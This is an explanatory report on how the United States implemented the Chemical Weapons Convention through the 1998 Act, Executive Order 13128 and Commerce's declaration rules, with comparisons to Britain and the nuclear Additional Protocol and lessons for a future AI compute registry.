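# The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act and the Commerce Department's Regulations, and What They Suggest for a Compute Registry

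## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of a government, and how the 1998 Act came about

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, and 193 countries now belong to it. A member that holds chemical weapons must destroy them. Every member must also let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, check that its ordinary chemical industry is not producing new ones.

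In the United States, this second duty rests on the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (the Act) and the Commerce Department's Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (the Regulations). The State Department represents the country at the OPCW, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects reports from companies. The arrangement interests writers on AI governance because a government that wanted a reliable list of the large AI computing facilities on its territory would face a similar job. Private firms own most of those facilities too, and other countries might want proof that the list is complete.

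### Declarations, access and a national law

Toxic chemicals have too many peaceful uses for a treaty to ban them outright. Article VI of the Convention therefore gives members the right to produce, use and transfer them for any purpose the treaty does not prohibit, from farming and medicine to domestic riot control. In return, members must accept verification. Each member must submit an initial declaration of its relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it, and further declarations every year. A national declaration draws on filings from individual plants, each of which reports past or planned activity with covered chemicals above a set quantity. The member must also give OPCW inspectors access to its facilities. To protect industry, the article requires inspectors to avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical work, and members to apply the article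 in a way that does not hamper economic or technological development.

These duties fall on governments, and in most countries the government does not own the chemical plants. A government cannot declare what a private factory made last year unless a law requires the factory to report it. Article VII addresses this by requiring each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids to a state, to back the ban with criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad. Each member must also name a National Authority, the office through which the OPCW and other members contact the government.

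The Convention lets each government decide how to divide the work internally. In its guidance on national implementation, the OPCW accepts either a central body that handles everything or an office that acts as a liaison between the OPCW and several departments. A country with hardly any chemical industry may need only one or two officials in an existing ministry, while a country with a large one may set up a separate agency. The United States has a large chemical industry but chose the liaison model, with the State Department as National Authority and the Commerce Department handling most of the contact with companies. The treaty did not require this split, so a government that borrows from the American system for another technology could divide the work differently.

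### Three schedules, a residual category and two kinds of inspection

The Convention ranks chemicals on three lists, which it calls schedules. Three things decided a chemical's place: its toxicity, its history of use in war and its commercial value, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), the first edition of the Regulations. (The bureau took its present name, BIS, in 2002.)

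Schedule 1 holds warfare agents and their closest precursors, for which industry has little or no use. The most familiar one in civilian use is probably saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories buy in milligram amounts for medical and diagnostic work. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help to make weapons but also have a commercial market. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas and a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* mentions metal plating, perfume and leather tanning among the trades that these lists affect.

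A further category covers plants that make nothing on the three schedules. An unscheduled discrete organic chemical (UDOC) is any carbon compound not on the schedules, except carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. Acetone, the solvent in nail-polish remover, is one. The Bureau of Export Administration explained that it required declarations because a factory that synthesizes organic chemicals on a large scale has equipment that could also make warfare agents or their precursors. Unlike the schedules, which attach duties to particular substances, the UDOC rule attaches them to productive capacity.

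Most declared sites fall under the UDOC rule. *Problems and Prospects of CWC Implementation After the Fourth Session* (Kelle 1999) reported that by 29 April 1999 members had declared 24 Schedule 1 facilities, 315 Schedule 2 plant sites, 392 Schedule 3 plant sites and 3,542 other chemical production facilities. The last group made up about 83 percent of the total, which did not yet include the United States.

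Because the rules cover so many chemicals, companies also have to make the first judgment about which of theirs are covered. When a commenter asked for a full list of covered chemicals with registry numbers, the Bureau of Export Administration declined. By conservative estimates there were at least 25,000, with new ones appearing daily, and the bureau thought a qualified chemist could tell from the schedules whether a given chemical was covered. It offered to rule on doubtful cases.

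Declared sites above a further threshold, usually higher than the one for filing, are open to routine inspection, which does not imply any suspicion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, inspectors confirm that the declaration is accurate, that the plant serves a commercial purpose, that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals. A member that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, declared or not. Challenge inspections make up for a weakness of any register that depends on filings, since cheats will not declare their sites.

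Congress weakened challenge inspections in the Act by allowing the President to refuse any that could threaten national security interests. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, argued that this directly contradicts the Convention, under which members must accept challenge inspections anywhere on their territory and without delay. The Convention allows the OPCW's Executive Council to block an inspection by a three-quarters vote, but a single government cannot block one.

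### From ratification to the Regulations

The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, by 74 votes to 26. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents agreed on 28 conditions and agreed to drop five "killer" conditions that would have stopped the President from ratifying. The 28 conditions bind the President under the terms of the resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997), and some of them concern chemical samples and harm to American business. On 25 April, Clinton promised to carry them out in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and the United States ratified the Convention the same day.

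The government had 30 days from 29 April 1997 to submit its first declaration, and it had no means of meeting that deadline. It could declare its own weapons stocks, but nothing yet obliged private chemical companies to report to anyone for the Convention's purposes. Three further steps were needed, and they took place one after another.

Congress passed the Act as part of a large year-end spending bill, which became law on 21 October 1998, almost 18 months after ratification. The Act authorized the government to require reports from companies and admit foreign inspectors, and President Clinton divided these tasks among the departments in Executive Order 13128 of 25 June 1999. Commerce proposed rules on 21 July, received comments from 18 respondents, and published the Regulations on 30 December 1999. They took effect the same day, two years and eight months after ratification.

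Companies got much less time than the government had taken, with their first filings due three months later, on 30 March 2000. A plant that had handled enough of a Schedule 2 chemical in the mid-1990s had to report its activity for each year from 1994 to 1996, and the filings also covered 1997, 1998 and 1999.

The US government submitted its declarations for the three schedules to the OPCW in April 2000, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hersh and colleagues, 2001). They were nearly three years late. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* gives the due date as July 1997, but Article VI sets it at 30 days after the treaty takes effect for a country. Until the declarations were submitted, the United States was in what arms control specialists called technical non-compliance.

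The evidence suggests that industry did not cause the delay, which matters for anyone who hopes to copy the model. American chemical companies had helped to negotiate the Convention since the 1970s and had hosted trial inspections, and Levy gives them part of the credit for the Senate vote. She blames the missing declaration on a "bureaucratic logjam" and a lack of focus in the administration. The Arms Control Association likewise describes years of wrangling between agencies. Neither account names a company that caused the delay.

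### How other members took it

Factories in other countries received some of the inspections that would otherwise have gone to American ones. At the members' annual conference in The Hague, which opened on 28 June 1999, Germany, speaking for the European Union, complained that EU countries had hosted 64 percent of Schedule 2 inspections and 54 percent of Schedule 3 inspections in 1998. It attributed this to the failure of "a State Party with a major chemical industry" to file. Europe has a large chemical industry and would have had many inspections anyway, so the American failure to file explains only part of those percentages.

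The OPCW's budget plan for 2000 gives a better idea of how much inspection work was waiting on the United States. Kelle reports that planners expected 57 first-time inspections of Schedule 2 sites that year and set aside 36 of them for members that had not yet declared such sites, which in practice meant the United States. Another 14 American visits were due before the end of 1999. The American delegate then told the conference that a declaration was unlikely "before early next year at best". Members agreed on the budget only by adding fallback rules. If the 14 visits did not take place, the inspections would go to other countries with declared Schedule 2 sites; if the Americans were later still, the unused ones would become visits to other types of plant. The same delegate objected to some members' demand that no plants be reinspected until every country had received its first inspections.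 Kelle found the objection odd coming from a country that was itself in breach.

The United States was not the only member to fall behind. Two years after the Convention took effect, 29 members had still not submitted initial declarations, though many of them had little chemical industry to declare. It was the American delay that upset the inspection schedule. Levy cites a June 1999 warning from the OPCW's Director-General that industry inspections would proceed at only "a token rate" in the second half of the year, although his staff could have managed two or three a week.

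On 8 May 2000 the Commerce Department announced that 84 American sites with the most sensitive chemicals were open to inspection (Bureau of Industry and Security, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month*, 2000). It was still processing data on an estimated 475 more sites that made less sensitive organic chemicals. By then the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industry inspections elsewhere, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Commerce expected 18 American sites to receive first inspections that year, half the number the OPCW had tentatively planned for Schedule 2 alone. The OPCW finished the first of these inspections before its members met again in mid-May. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* later judged that a failure of American leadership was at least partly to blame for many of the treaty's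 early problems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) revised the Regulations on 27 April 2006, deleting the start-up filings, which had been due long before, and adding a system for filing online. The revision also gave BIS the authority to ask any company for information showing whether it is complying, and the company must answer by the date in the request. This filled a gap, because companies decide for themselves whether they are covered and BIS needs a way to question those it has never heard from.

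### Compute registries and the 1998 precedent

A compute registry is a government record of large AI computing facilities, based on mandatory filings by their owners or operators. An entry would typically give a facility's location, its owner, and the type and number of its AI chips.

Some proposals would register the chips instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers of the most advanced chips report each transfer, so that the record tracks the chips as they change hands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines the two approaches. Chip owners and data-center operators would register what they hold and where with a central regulator, and every sale would require an update.

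Work on AI treaties draws on the Convention because it already makes commercial plants declare themselves and admit inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the OPCW as a case study, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes mandatory declarations of data-center infrastructure under a body modelled on it. Both focus mainly on the international level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also addresses domestic law. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, would require each country to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Private companies own many of those clusters. As evidence that a state can bind its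 own industry to such a treaty, the draft's commentary cites the 1998 Act and the Commerce rules, along with the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

According to the commentary, a precedent can show that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it will do its job in a new field. The Act is good evidence of feasibility, because Congress required hundreds of private sites to report their production and admit foreign inspectors, and the companies complied.

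The US record on deadlines is less encouraging. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to deliver its first register, with updates at least every 90 days. The Convention allowed 30 days, and the United States took almost three years, even though its chemical industry supported the treaty. Nearly all of that time went into passing the Act, issuing the order and writing the rules. To meet a 120-day deadline for registering data centers, a government would need its own law, order and rules in place before it ratified.

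## Which department does what under the Act and Executive Order 13128

Congress set the State Department's role in the Act itself and left the President to assign most of the remaining work. President Clinton assigned the industry side to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13128. Chemical companies file declarations with BIS, and a Commerce official escorts the inspectors, under an arrangement that a later President could change by signing another order.

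### What the Act assigns

Section 101(a) of the Act (22 U.S.C. § 6711) requires the President to designate the State Department as the National Authority, leaving the President no choice of department. Under subsection (b), the National Authority is the contact point for the OPCW and the other members, and it carries out the Act in coordination with an interagency group. That group consists of the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the Attorney General, and the heads of any other agencies the President thinks necessary. Under subsections (c) and (d), the Secretary of State directs the National Authority and can use the administrative powers that already come with the office.

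Subsection (e) has mattered most for Commerce, although it does not mention the department. It requires the President to designate, by executive order, the agencies that will issue the regulations. Congress listed no candidates and stated no preference, so Clinton could lawfully have given the whole job to State or Energy. The Secretary of State must report to Congress on the regulations, whichever agency issues them.

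The Act's operative text names Commerce only as a member of the interagency group and gives it no other role. Two other provisions relate to the department's work. Section 211 lets the President suspend or revoke the export rights of anyone who breaks the ban on chemical weapons. Section 103 requires export bans under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Commerce administered, against certain foreigners who help to leak American companies' secrets.

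State, by contrast, has many duties that Congress assigned to it directly. No OPCW inspection can take place in the United States without the National Authority's authorization. For a routine inspection, State must send the plant's owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. It must ensure that certain plants have written agreements on how inspections will run. A company that wants compensation because an inspector took its property must tell State a year before suing, and State must spend that year seeking redress by diplomacy and other means.

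Section 401 of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires rules that make companies submit their reports to the Director of the National Authority, who is the Secretary of State. In practice, companies send them to BIS. The order addresses this difference only indirectly, by having Commerce write the section 401 rules and by letting departments take on functions that the Act does not assign elsewhere. The simplest reading is that BIS collects the reports for the State Department and the Secretary of State remains legally responsible for them.

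### The order, clause by clause

*Executive Order 13128* (1999) has eleven sections and fills two pages of the Federal Register. Sections 1 and 2 repeat the Act by naming the State Department as National Authority and setting up the interagency group with the same four members. The State Department's rules also list the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, as a member of the group.

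Under section 3, State, Commerce and, where appropriate, other agencies each issue the regulations necessary for the Act and for Article VI of the Convention. Only Commerce issues the rules under section 401(a) of the Act, which make companies keep records and file reports. These rules form the core of the Regulations.

Section 4 gives the Secretary of Commerce three enforcement powers that the Act had placed elsewhere or left unassigned:

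- Commerce can obtain and execute warrants for inspections of the facilities it regulates. The Act had given this power to "the United States Government" without naming a department.
- It can suspend or revoke export privileges under section 211, a power the Act gave to the President. This sanction applies only to people who break the weapons ban itself, so a company that merely files late does not risk it.
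- It runs the proceedings for civil penalties and writes the rules for them, except for the steps that the Act reserves to the Secretary of State or the National Authority.

Section 5 lets State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and other agencies carry out functions that the Convention or the Act makes necessary but the Act does not assign to anyone. Commerce relies on it heavily. In the part of the Regulations that explains its authority, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites two delegations from the President, one to write regulations and one to carry out otherwise unassigned functions needed for reporting, monitoring and inspection. Neither the Act nor the order expressly makes Commerce the host of OPCW inspectors at private plants. The closest provision is the warrant clause, which presupposes that Commerce will be involved in inspecting the facilities it regulates. The Regulations give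 Commerce the host role by defining the Host Team Leader, who heads the American escort, as a representative of the Commerce Department.

Under section 6, the same four departments and others may help private facilities meet their reporting duties and prepare for inspections. Section 7, on the disclosure of company data, and section 9, on the FBI, are discussed below.

Section 8 directs the Secretary of Commerce to restrict chemical imports as far as the Convention requires, and it has a different legal basis from the rest of the order. It amends a November 1994 order in which Clinton declared a national emergency over weapons of mass destruction. The power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency. This one part of Commerce's work therefore lasts only if the President renews the emergency every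 year.

Responsibility for exports is more divided. Commerce regulates them under its general export regulations, and State does so under its arms regulations. Commerce and the Justice Department's Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives each have their own rules for imports.

Under section 10, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue to have Commerce, rather than another department, handle its file. Under section 11, the order took effect just after midnight on 26 June 1999.

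### State's checks on Commerce

Commerce writes the declaration rules, but State sets the date by which Commerce must issue them. State must also review and approve the rules before they are issued, in coordination with the interagency group, which gives Defense, Energy and the Attorney General a chance to object. The clause requiring this approval has no end date and, read literally, covers revisions of the Regulations as well as the first edition.

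State also decides whether to disclose a company's confidential business information in the national interest. The Act allows such disclosures but leaves the decision to "the United States Government". Section 7 of the order gives it to State, as the National Authority, again in coordination with the group, and forbids any disclosure that would harm national security or law enforcement. Commerce holds the filings and therefore most of this information, but it cannot decide by itself to disclose it in the national interest.

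State's own *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (eCFR, 1999), published on the same day as Commerce's, add further checks. If inspectors ask a plant for a chemical sample, the owner must normally provide it. If the department in charge of the facility doubts that the request meets the conditions, for example because taking the sample could endanger the plant or national security, it must refer the matter to State, which decides with the group. Commerce's Office of Export Enforcement can request a civil penalty case, but only the Secretary of State can open one, by issuing a Notice of Violation and Assessment (NOVA).

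This layering probably resulted partly from the dispute between agencies that delayed the Regulations. *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation* (Arms Control Association, 1999) reports that a "bureaucratic turf battle" between State and Commerce held up the order for six months, but does not explain which powers they were fighting over. Section 3 does look like a compromise, since Commerce got to write the Regulations and State got a deadline and a veto.

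Commerce proposed its rules within four weeks of Clinton signing the order, which suggests that it already had a draft. The six months were a small but avoidable part of the whole delay. Congress had not specified which department would write the rules, and the departments had strong reasons to contest the choice. A law on data centers that left the same choice to the President would invite the same dispute.

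### Defense, Energy and the government's own plants

The Regulations apply to everyone in the United States except Defense Department facilities, Energy Department facilities, and those of any other federal agency that has told the National Authority it wants to be excluded. Under the Convention, an excluded agency is still responsible for declarations and inspections at its own sites, and State's rules call it the lead agency for them. Energy's sites include the National Laboratories and the nuclear weapons complex. Sites that contractors run for an excluded agency count as the agency's own.

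If an agency leases a building to a private company that can choose what to do there, the site counts as private for this purpose and Commerce is in charge, even though the agency owns the building.

The two departments' definitions leave a small gap. Under Commerce's rules, a civilian agency that never asks to be excluded stays within the Regulations. State's definition makes Commerce the lead agency only for facilities that no federal agency owns and operates or leases and operates. Other agencies lead for their own sites only if they have opted out. Read literally, the definitions require a federal laboratory whose parent agency never opted out to follow Commerce's rules, but give it no lead agency. The gap probably causes little trouble in practice, but it shows how easily rules written by two departments can become inconsistent.

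Defense has one job concerning private industry, and the Act assigns it directly. Under section 310, the Secretary of Defense may help a private plant prepare for an inspection if the owner asks. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's current summary of the order uses the department's newer name, the Department of War.) The owner normally repays the cost. State repays it for small businesses, and for companies that handle no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals and exceeded a production threshold for less sensitive ones the year before. The threshold is 200 metric tons of UDOCs, or 30 tons of Schedule 3 chemicals or UDOCs that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The repayment rules cover only help from Defense, although the order lets State, Commerce and Energy help plants too.

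### Justice and the FBI

The Act assigns the Justice Department and the FBI work that Commerce could not easily do. The Attorney General can sue anyone who breaks the weapons ban for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. In an emergency involving a chemical weapon, the Attorney General can ask the Secretary of Defense for military help. The Attorney General can also sue an OPCW inspector's home country if the inspector's conduct costs the US government money and that country refuses to reimburse it.

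The Act requires an FBI special agent to accompany every OPCW inspection team in the United States, even on routine inspections. The same section bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining. Congress presumably wanted to assure companies that a treaty inspection would not become a check on pollution or workplace safety.

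Section 9 of the order requires an agency to refer a case to the FBI if its investigation under the order or the Regulations turns up a possible violation of the weapons ban. The FBI then coordinates the investigation and must promptly tell the agency of any action it takes. Commerce can therefore investigate a missing declaration itself, but it must refer the case to the FBI if the omission seems to conceal a weapon.

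The table lists the main functions. "Order" means Executive Order 13128, and section numbers are those of the Act unless the entry names another source.

| Function | Department | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the OPCW and other members | State | Section 101; Order, section 1 |
| Coordination among departments | State, with the interagency group | Section 101(b); Order, section 2 |
| Rules on company records and declarations | Commerce; State sets the date and approves | Section 401(a); Order, section 3 |
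| Authorizing inspections and notifying owners | State | Sections 303 and 304 |
| Hosting inspectors at private plants | Commerce | Order, section 5; the Regulations |
| Warrants for inspections of private plants | Commerce | Section 305; Order, section 4(a) |
| Accompanying every inspection team | FBI | Section 303 |
| Deciding disputes over samples | State, with the interagency group | Section 304(f); State's rules |
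| Helping private plants to prepare | Defense; also State, Commerce, Energy and others | Section 310; Order, section 6 |
| Disclosing company data in the national interest | State, with the interagency group | Section 404(c); Order, section 7 |
| Opening a civil penalty case | State | Section 501(a) |
| Investigating and running penalty cases | Commerce | Order, section 4(c) |
| Suspending export privileges | Commerce | Section 211; Order, section 4(b) |
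| Restricting chemical imports | Commerce | Emergency powers law; Order, section 8 |
| Investigating suspected chemical weapons offenses | FBI | Order, section 9 |
| Declarations and inspections at government sites | Defense, Energy and agencies that opt out | State's rules; the Regulations |

### If a later President moved the work

The U.S. Code still prints the order as Clinton signed it. Any of the four Presidents since could have moved Commerce's rulemaking, warrants, export sanctions and penalty cases to another department without asking Congress. In July 2003 George W. Bush did delegate another duty under the Act, the annual report on inspections that it requires from the President.

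State would remain the National Authority, and its Secretary would still have to authorize inspections and open penalty cases. The Secretary of Commerce would keep a seat in the interagency group, perhaps without any remaining duties there. A President could remove State's power to approve the declaration rules, which comes from the order, but section 401 would still require State to ensure that such rules exist.

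The Act also restricts who could take over. The Environmental Protection Agency could collect declarations, and it already regulates chemical plants and has staff who know them. But the Act bars its employees from accompanying an inspection team, so another department would have to host the inspectors, and different agencies would handle the filings and the inspections.

A transfer would require considerable paperwork. The new agency would have to issue its own rules or take over Commerce's, which would presumably bind companies until it did. State would have to rewrite its enforcement rules, since they name Commerce's offices and lawyers. State has already let those rules fall out of date, as they still call BIS by its old name, the Bureau of Export Administration.

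Very little in the Act or the order protects the arrangement that companies now deal with. The Act requires them to report and makes State responsible. The habits and expertise BIS has built up since 1999 depend on a delegation that every President since Clinton has left alone.

### Britain: one department for the treaty and the industry

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention evidently find it easier to name a National Authority than to give it the power to demand information. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counted 192 of 193 members with a National Authority by the end of July 2025. Only 166 had reported a law to implement the Convention, and 130 had one that covered all the basic measures the OPCW expects of every member. These figures come from the members' own reports.

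Britain has put its National Authority and the industry work in the same department. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes an office that deals with about 350 organizations a year, passes their information to the OPCW and monitors compliance with the 1996 Act. Its remit includes the Crown Dependencies, such as Jersey, and the Overseas Territories. The office collects declarations through its own secure online database, and no second department has to approve its rules before it can ask a company for data.

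In 2025 one organization filed a declaration for Schedule 1 chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for UDOCs. In a separate category, 253 organizations reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the office adds up into national totals for the OPCW. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these reports, so much of the office's caseload is firms that handle very little. The chemical industry it monitors has shrunk since 1997, when 132 organizations declared UDOCs, twice as many as in 2025, and 11 declared Schedule 3 chemicals.

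Every British declaration reached the OPCW on time. The UK submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, and its forecasts for 2026 about six weeks early.

The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at UDOC plants, and one of those included sampling and analysis. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defense laboratory, where inspectors visited the country's one declared Schedule 1 facility and the site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. None left unresolved issues. Eleven organizations held new licenses to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals, two of them for production.

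The single department may not explain Britain's punctuality, because Britain also had its law in 1996, before the Convention took effect, and its industry is much smaller than the American one. In 2000 Britain had 21 filings for scheduled chemicals and 142 for UDOCs, against 84 and an estimated 475 American sites. The ratio is rough because the British figures count organizations and the American ones count sites. The British case does show that one department can manage the whole job for an industry of that size.

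Even Britain splits the work. One body deals with the OPCW and collects declarations, while a joint unit based in the Department for Business and Trade handles export licenses. In the United States, BIS collects declarations and runs export controls, and another department deals with the OPCW.

The two countries' reporting requirements also differ. British law requires a yearly report to both Houses of Parliament, and the department publishes it with tables of filings and inspections going back to 1997. The American Act requires an annual report to six congressional committees, in classified and unclassified versions. It must cover more than the British report, including the cost of each inspection and the name of every company that filed.

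### The Additional Protocol: Commerce takes what the nuclear regulator leaves

The United States used the State and Commerce model a second time, for nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civil nuclear work to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Additional Protocol to the American agreement with the IAEA extends that monitoring and reporting to more parts of the civil nuclear fuel cycle. Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act in December 2006, and President Bush put it into effect with Executive Order 13458 of 4 February 2008.

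This time Congress listed candidates. Section 8111 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code has the President designate, by executive order, the agencies that will write and enforce the regulations. These may include State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear facilities. The President may also choose agencies not on the list, and none of the six is guaranteed a role. The President also chooses which agencies handle enforcement, whereas the chemical Act has the Secretary of State open every civil penalty case.

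State handles American relations with the IAEA, as it does with the OPCW, and Commerce again regulates industry, but only part of it. The *Additional Protocol Regulations*, issued by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover companies and other persons whose nuclear activities are not already regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or an Agreement State (a state that has taken over some of the Commission's licensing). Firms with a nuclear license therefore keep their existing regulator, while a maker of specialized equipment that needs no license reports to Commerce.

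Commerce's nuclear rules also exempt some government sites. The copy at CustomsMobile (2008) lists Energy, Defense, Central Intelligence Agency and State Department locations. The chemical Regulations exempt two departments and let any other agency ask for an exemption, but the nuclear rules don't give other agencies that option.

The advantage of the chemical arrangement is that any private plant deals with one department, whatever it makes. The nuclear arrangement spares a licensed firm a second regulator, but both regulators have to agree on a clear boundary between licensed and unlicensed work.

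The nuclear version took longer to set up. The order came almost 14 months after the law, compared with eight months for chemicals. Commerce published its rules on 31 October 2008, 22 months after the law, compared with 14 months for chemicals. The delay did much less harm, because the government finished this work before it let the Protocol take effect for the United States in January 2009. No American declaration was overdue while the departments sorted out their roles.

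## How a company's declaration reaches the OPCW

A declaration begins with a company's own count of what it made. *Part 711* of the Regulations, the general chapter on filing, makes the facility's owner, operator or a senior manager responsible for sending the forms to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company that cannot tell how the rules classify a chemical can send BIS the chemical's name and structural formula, and BIS must answer in writing within ten working days.

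### Who must file

Companies file declarations by plant site, a single location that may contain several plants. Each category of chemical has its own part of the Regulations and its own counting rules.

*Part 712* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations requires a declaration from any facility that makes more than 100 grams a year in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which are the warfare agents and their closest precursors. A company planning to pass that amount for the first time must send BIS a technical description of the facility 200 days before it starts. It may go ahead unless BIS objects within 30 days of receiving the description. A company must also notify BIS 45 days before it exports or imports any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical, except that three days are enough for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use.

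Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 713*, a plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produced, processed or consumed more than a threshold amount. The threshold is 1 kilogram for BZ, an incapacitating agent; 100 kilograms for PFIB, a toxic gas, and Amiton, a nerve agent that began as a pesticide; and one metric ton for the precursors that make up the rest of the list. Amounts from the three activities are not added together. A plant that made 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumed 300 kilograms has nothing to declare, because neither amount exceeds one metric ton.

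A site must file a Schedule 2 declaration if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. A plant that made enough BZ in 2002 and none afterwards therefore still had to declare zero production for 2003 and 2004.

Schedule 3 is simpler because only production counts under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 714*. The threshold is 30 metric tons of any one chemical. The bureau's *Part 715* covers sites that made more than 200 tons of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs) in total, or more than 30 tons of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. It leaves out polymers, oil refining products, anything made by a biological process such as fermentation, and sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, so much of the petrochemical industry never files.

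| Category | What counts | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production last year, or expected next year | 100 grams in total | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption in any of the last three years, or expected next year | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
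| Schedule 3 | Production last year, or expected next year | 30 metric tons of one chemical | 200 metric tons of one chemical |
| UDOCs | Production by synthesis last year | 200 metric tons in total, or 30 of one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 metric tons in total |

A Schedule 3 chemical in a mixture counts only if it makes up at least 80 percent of the mixture, while for most Schedule 2 chemicals the cut-off is 30 percent. These rules are easy to get wrong. BIS itself made an error in Part 713, where an example treats 3 kilograms of Amiton as reportable because it exceeds "the declaration threshold of 1 kilogram". The rule a few lines above sets that threshold at 100 kilograms.

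Companies can report quantities less precisely for less dangerous chemicals. They declare Schedule 1 chemicals to the nearest gram and most Schedule 2 chemicals to the nearest 10 kilograms. For Schedule 3 chemicals, they give only a range, such as 30 to 200 tons or 200 to 1,000 tons.

### The filing calendar

A site with scheduled chemicals normally files two declarations a year. The declaration on past activities covers the previous calendar year and is due on 28 February. The declaration on anticipated activities covers the next calendar year and is due on 3 September. UDOC sites don't file a declaration on anticipated activities. If nothing in last year's filing has changed, a UDOC site can send a one-page form confirming that.

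These dates leave the government time to assemble a national declaration before its own deadlines under the Convention. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out those deadlines.

| Filing | Company's deadline at BIS | Government's deadline at the OPCW | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's activity, all categories | 28 February | 31 March (30 March in leap years) | 31 |
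| Next year's Schedule 1 activity | 3 September | 2 October | 29 |
| Next year's Schedule 2 and 3 activity | 3 September | 1 November | 59 |
| A Schedule 1 export or import | 45 days before | 30 days before | 15 |

The Schedule 1 forecast has the tightest annual deadline, but few facilities have to make one. The February declarations are probably the most work for BIS, because every category arrives at once and BIS has a month to check the forms, query the odd ones and total the national figures.

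Exporters and importers must also report by 28 February if they traded more than 30 tons of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year. This includes trading companies that make nothing and sites too small to declare. The thresholds for Schedule 2 trade match those for production. The Regulations call these filings reports, to distinguish them from declarations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, declarations contain information about a particular facility, which goes to the OPCW. The government uses only the quantities from reports, adds them up by country and sends the OPCW a national total for each chemical. Other members also send totals, so the OPCW can compare American exports to a country with that country's imports from the United States without learning which company shipped what.

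### A plant that grows past the inspection threshold

Suppose a site has one plant making phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical that is used to make pesticides and can also be used to make nerve agents. The plant made 150 tons in 2025, and the company expects to continue at that rate.

By 3 September 2025 the company has told BIS that it expects to make 30 to 200 tons in 2026. By 28 February 2026 it declares its 2025 output, again as 30 to 200 tons, on forms that identify the site, the plant and the purpose of production. By 31 March the United States includes the site in its declaration to the OPCW. The site is now on the international register, but at 150 tons it is not open to routine inspection. On 3 September 2026 the company files the same range for 2027.

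In November 2026 the company decides to install a second reactor, which will start on 1 January 2027 and raise output to 350 tons a year. The September forecast is now wrong. The company must file a declaration of additionally planned activity, both because output will leave the declared range and because it will pass the inspection threshold. The form is due on 17 December 2026, 15 days before the larger production starts.

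The forecast alone makes the site subject to routine inspection, before the new reactor has made anything. By 28 February 2028 the company declares its 2027 output as 200 to 1,000 tons. If orders then fall sharply and the plant makes only 150 tons in 2028, the site remains subject to inspection for the rest of that year, because the test also covers the previous year's output.

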